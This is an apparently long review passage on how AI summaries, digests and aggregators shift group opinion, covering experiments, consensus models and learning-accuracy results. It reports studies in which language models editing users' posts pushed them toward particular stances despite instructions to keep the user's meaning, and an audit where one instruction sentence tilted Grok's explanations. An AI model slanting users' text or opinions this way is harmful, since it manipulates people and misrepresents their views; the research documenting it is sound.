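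Govers and colleagues found no significant effect of either kind of summary on participants' willingness to engage, though the tone of the thread did affect it. The two teams' findings may not conflict, because willingness to join a discussion differs from activity in an interactive one, and an experiment with 144 people can easily miss a modest effect.

A large fall in participation might not change the reported split. If a tenth of the 50 new commenters on the high-street closure drop out, in equal proportion from each side, 27 supporters and 18 opponents remain, still 60% in favour. The split shifts only if one side leaves at a higher rate, for instance because its members think they are outnumbered. Overall engagement figures can't show whether this has happened, so an experiment would need to record each participant's opinion before showing the summary, then compare how often the two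 sides post.

### Conformity, anchoring and reactance

Psychologists have several explanations for why a summary might change people's views, and these make different predictions. One is conformity, in which readers shift towards what most other people appear to think, either because they treat the number of people who hold a view as evidence for it or because they want to fit in. If conformity is the cause, a summary should have more influence when it makes the size of the majority obvious than when it hides it. Both of Govers and colleagues' main results are consistent with this prediction.

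But conformity does not easily explain the search experiment. Its summaries listed the benefits or harms of raw milk without indicating how many people drink or approve of it. Readers might have assumed that the summary reflected general opinion, but the researchers did not ask them about this.

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information one receives. Xu and colleagues tested for it by placing the summary at the top or in the middle of the page. Harm summaries changed attitudes by 0.26 points more at the top than in the middle. For benefit summaries the difference was 0.15 points, which was not significant on its own. Position did not reliably affect intentions or policy support.

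Combining these figures with the average effects suggests that summaries at the top moved attitudes by about 0.45 to 0.53 points, and those in the middle by about 0.27 to 0.30. More than half of the effect therefore remained when the summary was no longer first. Anchoring could explain the rest, though some of it may have come from more people noticing the summary at the top, which isn't anchoring in the strict sense.

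Anchoring better explains the changes in wording, and Heseltine and colleagues describe the summaries as informational anchors. It could also explain why prose summaries reduced opinion change in the simulated threads, if readers anchored on an impression of balance before they reached the comments. Conformity predicts the same reduction, so this result doesn't favor either explanation. Showing some people the summary before the comments and others the same summary afterward would help, because anchoring predicts that the order matters and simple conformity does not. *First Impressions* (2026) uses this design for shopping. Participants see real product reviews and an AI summary in stages, in different orders and sometimes in conflict, and the researchers compare how much each influences attitudes and purchase intent.

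Reactance is resistance to apparent pressure, which can lead people to move in the opposite direction. There is little sign that summaries push their opponents further away or provoke angrier replies, as reactance would. Conservatives who read the liberal history summaries became more liberal, by 0.19 points, and there was strong evidence that the conservative summaries had no effect on liberals. Heseltine and colleagues did not find a systematic rise in toxicity. Reactance could also explain the fall in engagement, but people may equally have stopped reading because the summary told them enough.

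Araújo's mathematical model assumes that people move away from positions far from their own, which he calls a hypothesis. These experiments don't support that assumption, but they don't rule it out either, since few people feel a need to defend a position on the Seattle General Strike. Averages can also hide reactance if some people in a group move away while others move closer.

### What a single exposure leaves out

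All of these effects come from short studies. In the search experiment, the median participant finished the whole study, questionnaire included, in 4 minutes and 34 seconds. An attitude that shifts by 0.4 points after a minute of reading could shift back by the next morning.

Repeated summaries can move a reader's opinion further than a single summary only if some of each one's effect lasts until the next. Suppose each summary closes 10% of the gap between a reader's opinion and the summary's position. If the effects are permanent, ten summaries with the same slant close about 65% of the original gap. If each effect disappears before the next summary arrives, the reader never moves more than 10% of the way. Karell told Dolan that effects might accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, but that researchers had yet to find out.

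Some evidence from other tasks suggests that the effect builds up with repeated exposure. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves, across several kinds of judgement and several algorithms. But a shopkeeper on the high street has a previous position to protect, unlike someone judging an unfamiliar image. Repetition could also teach people to distrust or ignore the digest.

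The studies by Xu, Shu, Govers and their colleagues also did not measure the effect on later summaries. All of them used fixed texts, so one participant's response never changed what the next participant read. Researchers could test for this effect by summarising the first group's comments for a second group, then the second group's for a third, while comparison groups kept seeing the original summary. The difference between the two arrangements after several rounds would measure the feedback directly, whereas field data from Weibo and review sites can show it only indirectly.

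### How much weight do readers give the summary?

None of these experiments measured the summary weight λ, but the search experiment gives a rough range for it if the 12 search results can stand in for what other people say.

Under the update rule in the first section, a person with opinion x moves by h[(1 − λ)(p − x) + λ(s − x)]. Here p is the position of the search results and s that of the AI summary. People who saw benefit and harm summaries had the same search results and, because of random assignment, about the same average starting opinion. Subtracting one group's movement from the other's removes both p and x:

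difference between the groups = hλ × distance between the summaries

The difference in attitudes was 0.375 + 0.398, or about 0.77 points. The distance is harder to determine, because the researchers did not ask readers where they would place each summary on the attitude scale. It could be at most 5 points, the full length of the scale, but it might be 2 or 3 if readers saw the summaries as only moderately positive and negative. The step size is also unknown. The table gives the λ implied by each combination of distance and step size.

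| Step size h | Summaries 5 points apart | 3 points apart | 2 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | impossible | impossible |

Two cells are impossible because they would require λ to be greater than 1. Sampling error could move each figure up or down by roughly a fifth, which is small compared with the differences between cells, so a larger experiment of the same kind would help very little. Asking participants to rate the summary's position, or measuring their opinions before and after they read the page, would help much more.

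Participants in the history experiment read one account of each event and nothing from other people, so λ was effectively 1. Average opinions after the liberal and conservative versions differed by 0.31 points on a scale 4 points wide. This implies an h of about 0.08 if the texts were at opposite ends of the scale, or 0.16 if they were 2 points apart. An h this small would put λ in the search experiment near the top of its range. However, h is probably larger for a digest of the issue itself, because an account of a strike in 1919 is only indirect evidence about strikes today.

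Two comparisons also suggest that λ could be high. Other people's comments sometimes have so little influence that a summary could account for most of the change in opinion without being very persuasive. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), an experiment on social media comments without AI, found that supportive comments had little effect on attitudes and that the estimated effect of opposing comments was negative but imprecise. In the Habermas Machine trials, the balance of opinion shifted only in groups that read AI-written statements.

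The percentages experiment poses a more basic problem for the update rule. An accurate percentage display should have the same position as the comments below it, so s equals p and the rule predicts the same movement whatever λ is. But the percentages increased conformity. Readers may have perceived the percentages as more extreme than the comments, or the display may have added to the total influence instead of replacing some of the comments' influence. If it added to the total, h rises whenever a summary appears, and Araújo's assumption that people divide a fixed amount of influence between the summary and each other is wrong.

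For people who read the summary, the experiments are compatible with almost any λ from 0.15 to 1. Outside the laboratory, many people in a thread won't read it. If a quarter of them do, and those readers have a λ between 0.15 and 0.6, the average across the thread is only about 0.04 to 0.15. A sensible range for modelling a whole audience is therefore about 0.05 to 0.5, with higher values possible where nearly everyone reads the summary and few read the comments. The data cannot yet distinguish a λ of 0.2 from one of 0.3, so any prediction that depends on that difference is a guess.

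## When does a summary of the average produce consensus?

Most readers probably change their opinions only a little when they see an AI summary. But if the software writes a new summary after each change and people respond again, the small changes can add up. Under the simplest assumptions, they lead to complete agreement, even between groups that never hear each other.

### Two blocs and one average

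Suppose a town is arguing about how much of the time to close its high street to cars, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always). One bloc, 60% of the town, favours 0.2, the other 40% favour 0.8, and neither bloc listens to the other. Everyone reads a digest that gives the true average, 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. Each round, everyone moves 10% of the way towards that average, and the software then recomputes it. This 10% is hλ in the update rule from the first section, which could be a step size h of ½ times a summary weight λ of 0.2.

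If a is the opinion of the larger bloc, b that of the smaller and s the position in the digest, then:

a(k+1) = a(k) + 0.1[s(k) − a(k)]

b(k+1) = b(k) + 0.1[s(k) − b(k)]

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels s(k) and leaves b(k+1) − a(k+1) = 0.9[b(k) − a(k)]. The gap therefore shrinks by a tenth each round, from 0.6 to 0.54 to 0.486, and halves about every seven rounds. Multiplying the first line by 0.6 and the second by 0.4, then adding them, gives s(k+1) = s(k). The average therefore stays at 0.44, and both blocs approach it as the gap shrinks.

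Replacing s(k) with 0.6a(k) + 0.4b(k) in the first line gives a(k+1) = 0.96a(k) + 0.04b(k). This is a DeGroot model in which each member of the larger bloc gives 4% of their weight to people they never hear. The digest connects the network, and a connected DeGroot network reaches consensus. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it does so exponentially fast, at a rate that depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. Here that eigenvalue is 0.9.

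Suppose the digest gives the majority 70% of the weight instead of 60%, which is about what Araújo's amplification formula produces with a = 2. The gap still shrinks by a tenth per round because s cancels. Weighting the two lines by 0.7 and 0.3 shows that s again stays constant, now at 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, so the blocs meet there. The first digest understates the average by 0.06. The last digest is right because by then everybody holds 0.38, so an auditor who compared only the final digest with the final opinions would not detect the earlier error.

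Things change if people never quite let go of their original view. With a permanent 20% pull, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the first line becomes:

a(k+1) = 0.8{a(k) + 0.1[s(k) − a(k)]} + 0.2a(0)

The line for b changes in the same way. Subtracting one line from the other gives the gap between the blocs, D, which follows D(k+1) = 0.72D(k) + 0.2 × 0.6. The gap stops shrinking when D = 0.72D + 0.12, so D = 0.12/0.28, or about 0.43. The average is still 0.44, with the larger bloc at 0.27 and the smaller at 0.70.

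More generally, if r is the share of the distance that people move each round and g is the pull back to their original view, the share of the disagreement that survives is g/(g + r − gr). When r is 0.1, even a 1% pull preserves 9% of the disagreement. The previous section put the summary weight for a whole audience at roughly 0.05 to 0.5. With a step size of ½ and a 20% pull, 91% of the disagreement survives at the low end of that range and 50% at the high end.

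The outcome therefore depends heavily on which opinion people return to. If the 20% pull is towards their opinion in the previous round rather than their initial opinion, the gap shrinks by 8% per round instead of 10%, but still goes to zero.

### Predictions that change their own target

Machine learning researchers call the study of loops like this performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) defines performativity as a prediction's influence on what it predicts, which can make the prediction come true or fail. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of an election forecast that changes how people vote.

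Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, combined this idea with the Friedkin-Johnsen model. In their model each person has an innate opinion, and a platform recommends content based on its prediction of that person's opinion. The person begins each round somewhere between the two:

starting opinion = (1 − β) × innate opinion + β × prediction

The number β is the platform's influence. People then talk to their neighbours in a social network, giving weight α to what they hear and 1 − α to their starting opinion for that round. Finally, the platform observes the resulting opinions, retrains and makes new predictions. The process reaches equilibrium, called performative stability, when retraining no longer changes the predictions.

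In the simplest version the predictions are perfect, so the platform shows each person content that matches the opinion they last expressed. This can still bring people's opinions closer together. For example, if α is ½, two neighbours with innate opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 settle at 0.4 and 0.6 without a platform. If β is also ½, they begin the next round at 0.3 and 0.7, halfway between their innate opinions and the predictions. After talking they hold 0.43 and 0.57. Over further rounds the gap falls to 0.12, compared with 0.2 without the platform.

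Accurate predictions make opinions more alike because they describe opinions that conversation has already changed. Each prediction reflects some of the neighbour's influence, and in the next round the prediction replaces part of the person's innate view. The final gap between these two neighbours' opinions is 0.6(1 − β)/(3 − β), which reaches zero when β is 1.

Wu and colleagues prove that opinions settle for any β if the network is connected and at least one person gives some weight to their own starting opinion. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, the same α and the same β, the average opinion stays the same and the variance falls as β rises. Consensus requires a connected network in which everyone gives some weight to their neighbours and some to their own starting opinion, and β must approach 1. Opinions take more rounds to settle as β rises.

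A β of 1 means that people begin each round with the platform's prediction and have no lasting view of their own. No experiment so far suggests anything like that. The platform's influence isn't quite the same quantity as the summary weight, but if it lies in the same range of 0.05 to 0.5, the final gap between the two neighbours is between 0.19 and 0.12. In practice, the theorem means that accurate predictions reduce disagreement, with full consensus as the extreme case.

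If people are not stubborn towards their neighbours (α = 1), they reach consensus with or without the platform, but the platform can change which opinion they agree on. When influence between people is balanced, each person's innate opinion counts in proportion to their 1 − β, so the people who pay the least attention to the platform influence the consensus most. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) reaches a similar result, in which a single AI that aggregates everyone's beliefs changes how much each person's initial belief counts in the consensus.

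### People who never meet

Averaging brought the town's two blocs together. If the platform had instead predicted each person's opinion perfectly, it would have shown 0.2 to people who held 0.2 and 0.8 to people who held 0.8. Since the blocs don't talk to each other, nobody would have changed their opinion.

In the model of Wu and colleagues, a platform that can observe only some people predicts their opinions perfectly and uses their average as its prediction for everyone else. Abebe and Mendler-Dünner give an everyday example of how such predictions let one person influence a stranger in ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026). If someone browses five products on Amazon and buys a laptop, a person across the world who views the same five products tomorrow will probably get a recommendation for that laptop.

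A resident who ignores all their neighbours, has an innate opinion of 0 and gives the platform a weight of ½ holds an opinion of 0.25 if the observed people average 0.5, and 0.35 if that average rises to 0.7. When β is 1 for everyone, the whole population reaches consensus even if the unobserved people ignore their neighbours completely, provided that the observed people listen to each other.

This version is the closest to an opinion summary. The unobserved people correspond to readers of a digest who never post.

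The same route can spread a deliberate intervention. Suppose the platform keeps predicting a high value for one person regardless of what they think. That person influences their neighbours, the platform learns the neighbours' new opinions, and its next predictions reinforce them. The intervention also affects someone who ignores the platform, through their neighbours. In a group of ten people who all hear each other, with α at ½, the effect on such a person is about 2.9 times as large when the other eight have a β of 0.9 as when those eight also ignore the platform. A study that measured the platform's influence after a single round would miss most of this.

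To test the results outside these simplifying assumptions, Wu and colleagues ran simulations on two real social networks. One was 1,789 Yelp users linked by friendships who had all reviewed Acme Oyster House, with their star ratings as innate opinions. The other was 2,163 people on the social network Pokec, whose attitudes to smoking came from their profiles. The researchers compared perfect prediction with three imperfect methods: a plain average, linear regression and LightGBM, a widely used machine learning program. Each imperfect method used data from 80% of the people to predict the rest.

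With β at 1, the variance fell almost to zero within 50 rounds of retraining under all four methods. With perfect prediction, the variance fell steadily as β rose from 0 to 1, even though people in the Yelp network have different numbers of friends. In another simulation, changing the innate opinions of a tenth of the observed people changed the final opinion of a person who ignored their neighbours.

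The simulations show that consensus does not require a perfect predictor or a regular network. The ratings and friendships were real, but the program generated every change of opinion, so the simulations don't show that people behave this way. In most runs α and β were also high, averaging about 0.9.

### An AI with its own lean

The platform in that model returns what people expressed without adding any bias of its own. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that are biased, starting with the tools that help people write posts.

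The researchers gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics. In one task the models turned an argument into a post, and in the other they improved an existing tweet. The researchers instructed them to keep the user's voice and meaning. Five text classifiers then jointly scored each original and each edit from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The main analysis excluded edits that reversed the original's position, since few people would publish those.

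When Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, edited tweets to improve them, it moved them towards "in favour" on five of the six topics, including abortion and feminism, and towards "against" on atheism. More emphatic writing could not easily explain this, because it would push the two sides in opposite directions and largely cancel out. Models from different companies had similar leans. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the edits also favoured gun control and marijuana legalisation and went against the death penalty.

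A model's stated opinions are only a rough guide to how it edits. The correlation between the two was 0.41, and the models expressed a positive view of atheism but edited posts to be more negative about it. The experiment's main weakness is that no human readers judged the edits. The classifiers correctly identified the stance of 87% of human-written tweets, but they may make errors on polished AI prose that this figure doesn't reflect.

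Tsirtsis and colleagues then added the lean to the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Let ν be the AI's neutral point, the one opinion that it passes on unchanged, and let w be the strength with which it pulls every other opinion towards ν. If pᵢ(k) is the average of the people whom person i hears, then:

xᵢ(k+1) = (1 − g)[(1 − w)pᵢ(k) + wν] + g xᵢ(0)

The AI has the same effect as an extra neighbour whom everyone hears and whose opinion never changes. Because the rule is linear, shifting every post has the same effect as shifting only their average, so the equation also covers a slanted digest. The equation has the same form as the second section's formula for an answer engine that mixes people's views with its training.

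At equilibrium the average opinion is no longer where it started. If everyone has the same g and influence between people is balanced, then:

shift in the average = w(ν − starting average) × (1 − g)/[g + (1 − g)w]

The first part, w(ν − starting average), is the one-off bias, the change from a single pass through the AI. The second part is the amplification from people repeatedly hearing each other's altered opinions. It is greater than 1 whenever (1 − w)(1 − g) exceeds g.

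In the town, this AI has a neutral point of 0.7 and a w of 0.1, and the pull to original views is still 20%. Each bloc hears only its own members, but through the AI. A single pass would raise the average by 0.026, and the feedback loop multiplies that by 2.9, so the average rises by 0.074, from 0.44 to 0.51. The remaining gap between the blocs is 0.43, the same as with the accurate digest, but the average has crossed the middle of the scale. Without the pull to original views, both blocs end at 0.7 wherever they began, as they would with a fixed newspaper line.

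| AI in the two-bloc town | Final gap, 20% pull | Final average, 20% pull | Consensus with no pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate average | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average with 70% weight on the majority | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| AI with a neutral point of 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.7 |

A source that leans one way shifts average opinion more if it never revises its own opinion. *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for media sources. A source that starts 20% above the average of 1,000 people can raise that average by at most 0.12% if it revises its opinion as everyone else does, but by almost the full 20% if it never revises and its influence is strong.

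Some leans have no neutral point. For example, a digest that always reported 0.01 more than the current average would keep pulling people upwards until they reached the end of the scale. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) describes this pattern in groups of AI agents, where each exchange nudges the average in the same direction. The starting opinions then affect only how long the group takes to reach the end.

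Tsirtsis and colleagues ran simulations on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links to see how much amplification a realistic network might produce. They estimated Gemma's editing curve from the experiment and applied it to the posts of some users, the "adopters". On abortion, the average opinion began on the "against" side and stayed there without AI, but rose as the share of adopters increased. The shift was largest when people held weakly to their original views and when opinion was nearly balanced and the AI's bias was toward the minority side. In the most extreme setting, the shift was 8.9 times the one-off bias.

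That figure is the upper end of the range, not a forecast. The formula above can give an amplification of 8.9 only if the pull toward original views is about 10% or less. The simulation also assumed that adopters run every post through the AI and accept every edit. The AI stayed fixed, so it could amplify an existing lean but not learn a new one from the opinions it had changed.

### Where the lean comes from

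An audit of Grok, the AI model on the social network X, shows that the neutral point is partly a design choice. X has an "Explain this post" button that produces three bullet points of context. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated this feature using X's published instructions and ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. They then used another model to classify the 1,170 resulting claims.

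For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, a majority supported it and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated measurements, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points.

The instructions contained four guidelines on what makes a good answer, and the researchers removed them one at a time. Only the one asking for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" explained the imbalance. Without it, there was no statistically significant lean in either direction. The sample is small, covers a single topic and consists of posts from 2016. Still, Gemma's edits leaned the other way on the same issue. The neutral point is not fixed for AI in general, and a platform can move it by changing one sentence of the instructions.

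### Which assumptions matter

The two-bloc result assumes that the digest draws everyone's views toward it, that everyone trusts it equally and that everyone sees the same one. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time. Except where noted, the digest is accurate and nothing pulls people back toward their original views.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The 40% bloc moves 5% of the way per round, not 10% | The blocs meet at 0.54 |
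| The 40% bloc ignores the digest | Everyone ends at 0.8 |
| A tenth of each bloc ignores the digest | Everyone else meets at 0.44 |
| People ignore positions more than 0.3 from their own | The blocs meet at 0.51 |
| People ignore positions more than 0.2 from their own | Nobody moves |
| Everyone moves 10% away from the digest | The gap grows by a tenth per round |
| Each bloc's digest gives its own members 80% of the weight | The blocs meet at 0.5, more slowly |
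| Each bloc's digest covers only its own members | Nobody moves |

Unequal trust in the digest affects where people agree more than whether they agree. If the smaller bloc ignores the digest but the larger bloc keeps reading it, the smaller bloc's members still count in the average. The larger bloc moves towards that average, which shifts as the bloc moves, until everyone holds the smaller bloc's opinion of 0.8. Exact consensus fails only if some people on both sides ignore the digest, and even then most people can end up with the same opinion.

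It is more serious if the summary fails to attract people. The average of two distant blocs is a position that nobody holds, and at 0.44 it is 0.24 from the nearer bloc. If that is too far for anyone to take the average seriously, the loop never starts. If the average repels people, the loop drives them apart, as a later section explains.

Random variation in who posts and who reads matters less, but it changes what an observer would see. *Not Everyone Has a Voice, or an Ear, on Social Media* (2026) adds this variation to the Friedkin-Johnsen model and finds that opinions never stop fluctuating, although their expected values follow the ordinary model. A real thread would therefore fluctuate around its equilibrium, and a small change between two digests may be only random variation.

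Separate summaries are probably the most realistic threat to consensus, since answer engines can personalize their answers and people choose which engine to use. Some overlap is enough to preserve consensus, as the 80% row shows, but only if neither summary adds a slant. Out and colleagues analysed two sources that each track the population's average but report it with opposite slants. When equal numbers of people follow each source, the average doesn't change and the division becomes permanent. Each person's final opinion depends on which source they and the people around them follow.

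When one source has more followers, the average also drifts in its direction. Suppose the town's larger bloc reads a digest that reports 0.1 less than the true average, and the smaller bloc reads one that reports 0.1 more. The gap between the blocs shrinks to 0.2 and stays there. Because 60% of the town reads the lower figure, the average falls by 0.002 per round until the lower digest's figure reaches the bottom of the scale.

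## If opinions converge, do they converge on the right answer?

An accurate digest brought the town's two blocs together at 0.44 only because that was already their average. The calculation did not include any measure of whether 0.44 was a good answer. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2026) add a standard of accuracy and work out when an AI system moves a group towards or away from it.

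### An aggregator inside a network

Their model covers questions with a true answer, such as the percentage by which closing the high street would cut traffic injuries. Each person starts with one private signal, an estimate equal to the true value plus a random error, and receives no further evidence. The errors are independent, average zero and have the same spread for everyone. The benchmark is the plain average of all the signals, which is the best estimate someone could make if they could collect them all.

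Instead, people talk to each other as in the DeGroot model and consult an AI aggregator, which has no evidence of its own. Its output a(k) and people's beliefs xᵢ(k) follow two rules:

a(k+1) = ρa(k) + (1 − ρ) Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ(k)

xᵢ(k+1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(k) + βᵢa(k)

The training weight αᵢ is the share of the aggregator's data that reflects person i's beliefs. These weights can be unequal because some groups post more or attract more engagement. The refresh parameter ρ is the share of its previous output that the aggregator keeps each round, so a low ρ means fast refreshing. Reliance, βᵢ, is the share of person i's new belief that comes from the aggregator, and it equals the summary weight λ when the step size is 1. The aggregator's first output, produced before anyone has talked, is a weighted average of the private signals.

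If the network connects everyone and nobody relies completely on the aggregator, all beliefs converge on one value. The learning gap is the distance between that consensus and the plain average of the signals. AI improves learning if the gap is smaller with AI than without it.

### A majority twice the size of the minority

Suppose two thirds of the town live west of the high street and the rest live east of it, and any two people are five times as likely to be in contact if they live on the same side (a homophily of 5). A westerner then gives 10/11 of their weight to westerners, while an easterner gives 5/7 to easterners and 2/7 to westerners. Because all signals are equally good, the west should have a weight of 2/3 in the final answer.

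Without AI, the west gets more weight because easterners listen to the west much more than westerners listen to the east. The west's final weight, s, stays the same after another round of talk, so s = (10/11)s + (2/7)(1 − s), which gives s = 22/29, or about 0.759.

Now let everyone have a reliance of 0.2 on an aggregator with a refresh parameter of 0.5. The general formula then reduces to:

west's final weight = 0.537 × 0.759 + 0.463 × west's training weight

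The table assumes that the west's signals average 40% and the east's 10%.

| How the town combines its signals | Weight of the west | Final estimate | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (the benchmark) | 0.667 | 30.0% | 0 |
| Talk, no AI | 0.759 | 32.8% | 2.8 points |
| Talk and AI, training weight 0.667 | 0.716 | 31.5% | 1.5 points |
| Talk and AI, training weight 0.9 | 0.824 | 34.7% | 4.7 points |

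An aggregator that represents the town's two sides in proportion closes almost half the gap between the town and the benchmark, even though it contains no information that the residents lack. One trained mostly on west-side residents leaves the town further from the benchmark than if nobody had used AI.

Refreshing the aggregator more slowly strengthens both effects. With equal reliance, its first output has a weight of β/(1 − ρ + β) in the consensus, which is 29% when ρ is 0.5 and 67% when ρ is 0.9. When ρ is 0.9, proportional training lowers the west's weight to 0.690, while a training weight of 0.9 raises it to 0.865. A slow aggregator preserves opinions from before people influenced each other, which is valuable only if the opinions it captured were representative.

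### When no training weight works everywhere

A developer rarely knows how segregated a community is or how much each group relies on AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues looked for training weights that improve learning in every environment within a broad class. The relative size of the groups is fixed across this class, but each group's reliance on AI can be anything between 0 and 1. Homophily can take any value in a range that starts above twice the ratio of majority to minority and ends above 20 times that ratio. For the town, the range could run from 5 to 41.

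The main theorem establishes a threshold for ρ. Below it, when the aggregator refreshes quickly, the set of training weights that improve learning in every environment has zero measure, so it contains no interval. Above it, the set does contain an interval. The proof also shows that the threshold is at least 0.5, and that no training weight improves learning in every environment when ρ is 0.5 or less.

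Feedback explains this, because a fast aggregator mostly repeats current beliefs, which homophily and its own earlier output have already distorted. How much it distorts them further depends on who uses it. In the town, with homophily known to be 5 and ρ at 0.5, no single training weight for the west avoids further distortion in both of the following cases. In the extreme case where only easterners use the aggregator, it brings western views into eastern conversations, so the weight must be below about 0.54. If westerners rely on it for nearly everything and easterners ignore it, the weight must be above about 0.61, or the west's own evidence counts for too little.

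The theorem doesn't show that fast AI makes learning worse, and a developer who knows the environment can still improve it. An appendix to the paper proves that every fully known environment has a range of helpful training weights. In the worked example, any weight from about 0.36 to 0.76 helps, and 0.56 gives exactly the efficient answer. The efficient weight is lower than the west's share of the population because the aggregator has to offset the extra influence westerners get from talking to each other.

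Partial knowledge can also be enough. If the developer knew only that each side's reliance was between 0.1 and 0.3, the paper's formulas imply that any weight from 0.45 to 0.69 would improve learning at a homophily of 5. If homophily could also be anything from 5 to 41, only weights very close to 0.65 would work, and proportional training would no longer be safe. The impossibility result therefore depends partly on allowing extreme patterns of use, but even moderate uncertainty about both reliance and homophily leaves only a narrow range of weights that work.

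### Too much majority, or too much minority

The next table shows the west's final weight at three levels of homophily, with reliance still at 0.2 for everyone and ρ at 0.5. The target is always 0.667.

| Homophily | No AI | West's training weight 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.714 | 0.778 | 0.698 | 0.607 |
| 5 | 0.759 | 0.824 | 0.716 | 0.592 |
| 20 | 0.788 | 0.869 | 0.701 | 0.509 |

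Acemoglu and colleagues prove that an AI aggregator always worsens learning if both groups rely on it equally and the majority's training weight exceeds a threshold, which is 0.8 when the majority is twice as large as the minority. They also show that the harm grows with homophily, the tendency of people to learn mostly from their own group.

Favouring the minority has less predictable effects. In the last column, the aggregator gives the east 60% of the training weight, although it has a third of the people. At a homophily of 2, the west had little excess influence, so the correction overshoots and the gap is larger than without AI. At 5, the correction helps. At 20, it overshoots again because the two sides have little contact and the aggregator becomes their main link. The aggregator's share in the formula rises from 0.463 to 0.718, so the extra weight it gives the east has more effect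 on everyone. The researchers prove that, when reliance is low enough, minority-weighted training does harm at low homophily, helps at intermediate levels and does harm again at high levels.

A developer who sees that a minority is underrepresented can't choose the right correction from population figures alone, because the same reweighting that helps one community can harm a more segregated one.

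### How large is the error in practice?

The example exaggerates the stakes, because independent errors would almost never leave the two sides 30 points apart. The paper's formulas simplify in the same way by starting the majority at 1 and the minority at 0. If residents' errors are independent and typically 20 points, the averages of 2,000 westerners and 1,000 easterners will usually differ by less than a point, and any mixture of the two will be close to the truth. Even with a training weight of 0.9, the aggregator's consensus has a typical error only about 5% larger than the plain average's.

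This agrees with the classical result, summarized in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), that a large society averaging its beliefs reaches the truth if and only if no single member stays too influential as the society grows. A group of 2,000 people can be influential without breaking this condition, because it isn't a single member. A digest that draws mainly on three prolific commenters would be a danger, because their errors wouldn't average out.

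Groups can also be far apart because their members share an error, as they might if every westerner read the same exaggerated leaflet. Shared errors affect which weighting is best as well as how much the weighting matters. If each side has a shared error of about the same size, independent of the other's, and these errors outweigh individual ones, the best estimate gives each side half the weight regardless of its population. By that standard, the minority-weighted aggregator at a homophily of 20, which gives the west a weight of 0.509, is almost exactly right.

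Unequal knowledge has a similar effect. If easterners' errors had half the variance of westerners', the efficient weight of the west would also be one half. People can pass on some of this information by saying how sure they are. *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan, 2018) presents a model in which people share their confidence as well as their opinions, and the consensus reflects both the quality of each person's signal and their position in the network. A digest that reports people's opinions but not their confidence omits that information.

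### Local and global aggregators

People often know about different things. Suppose westerners have first-hand evidence about traffic injuries and easterners have it about shop takings. Acemoglu and colleagues compare a global aggregator, which uses the same training weights for every topic, with two local ones, each trained only on the group that knows its topic. Each group also relies more on the local aggregator for its own topic than the other group does. On each topic, uninformed people start with a belief of zero, so the ideal consensus gives the informed group all the weight.

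The table gives the informed group's weight in the town when homophily is 5, ρ is 0.5, and reliance on the global aggregator is 0.2. Reliance on each local aggregator is 0.2 in the informed group and 0.1 in the other group.

| System | Injuries (west informed) | Takings (east informed) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.759 | 0.241 |
| Global, proportional training | 0.716 | 0.284 |
| Two local aggregators | 0.856 | 0.509 |

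The researchers prove that local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having no AI, and that replacing them with a global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. The second result holds because the global aggregator uses the same training weights for both topics. Any increase in the west's influence therefore reduces the east's by the same amount, so the two figures in the global aggregator's row always add up to 1, while the local figures always add up to more than 1.

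This is a better argument for weighting by expertise than for keeping AI systems small. A single system that used different weights for each topic would avoid the problem, and an answer engine that retrieves different pages for each question may already do this to some extent. The model also treats ignorance as an estimate of zero. If uninformed residents said they didn't know and the software left them out, even a global digest would lose much of its disadvantage.

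### Questions without a correct average

Averaging improves accuracy here because each signal is the truth plus an error, and the errors partly cancel. Similarly, theorems about when majority votes are right require one of the alternatives to be correct in "an objective, voter-independent sense", according to *Jury theorems*.

Even if everyone agreed that closing the street would cut injuries by 30% and takings by 5%, they could still disagree about whether the closure is worth it. A parent who cares most about safety and a shopkeeper who cares most about income aren't making noisy measurements of the same quantity. The average of their preferences is a compromise, and a consensus that departs from it isn't mistaken. The learning gap therefore doesn't apply to how much of the time the street should be closed.

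The influence weights are still meaningful for such questions. With a training weight of 0.9, the third of the town that lives in the east has 18% of the influence on the outcome. That may be unfair, but judging fairness requires its own standard, such as equal influence on an average or a majority vote. Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual views, covers preferences as well as judgments (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*).

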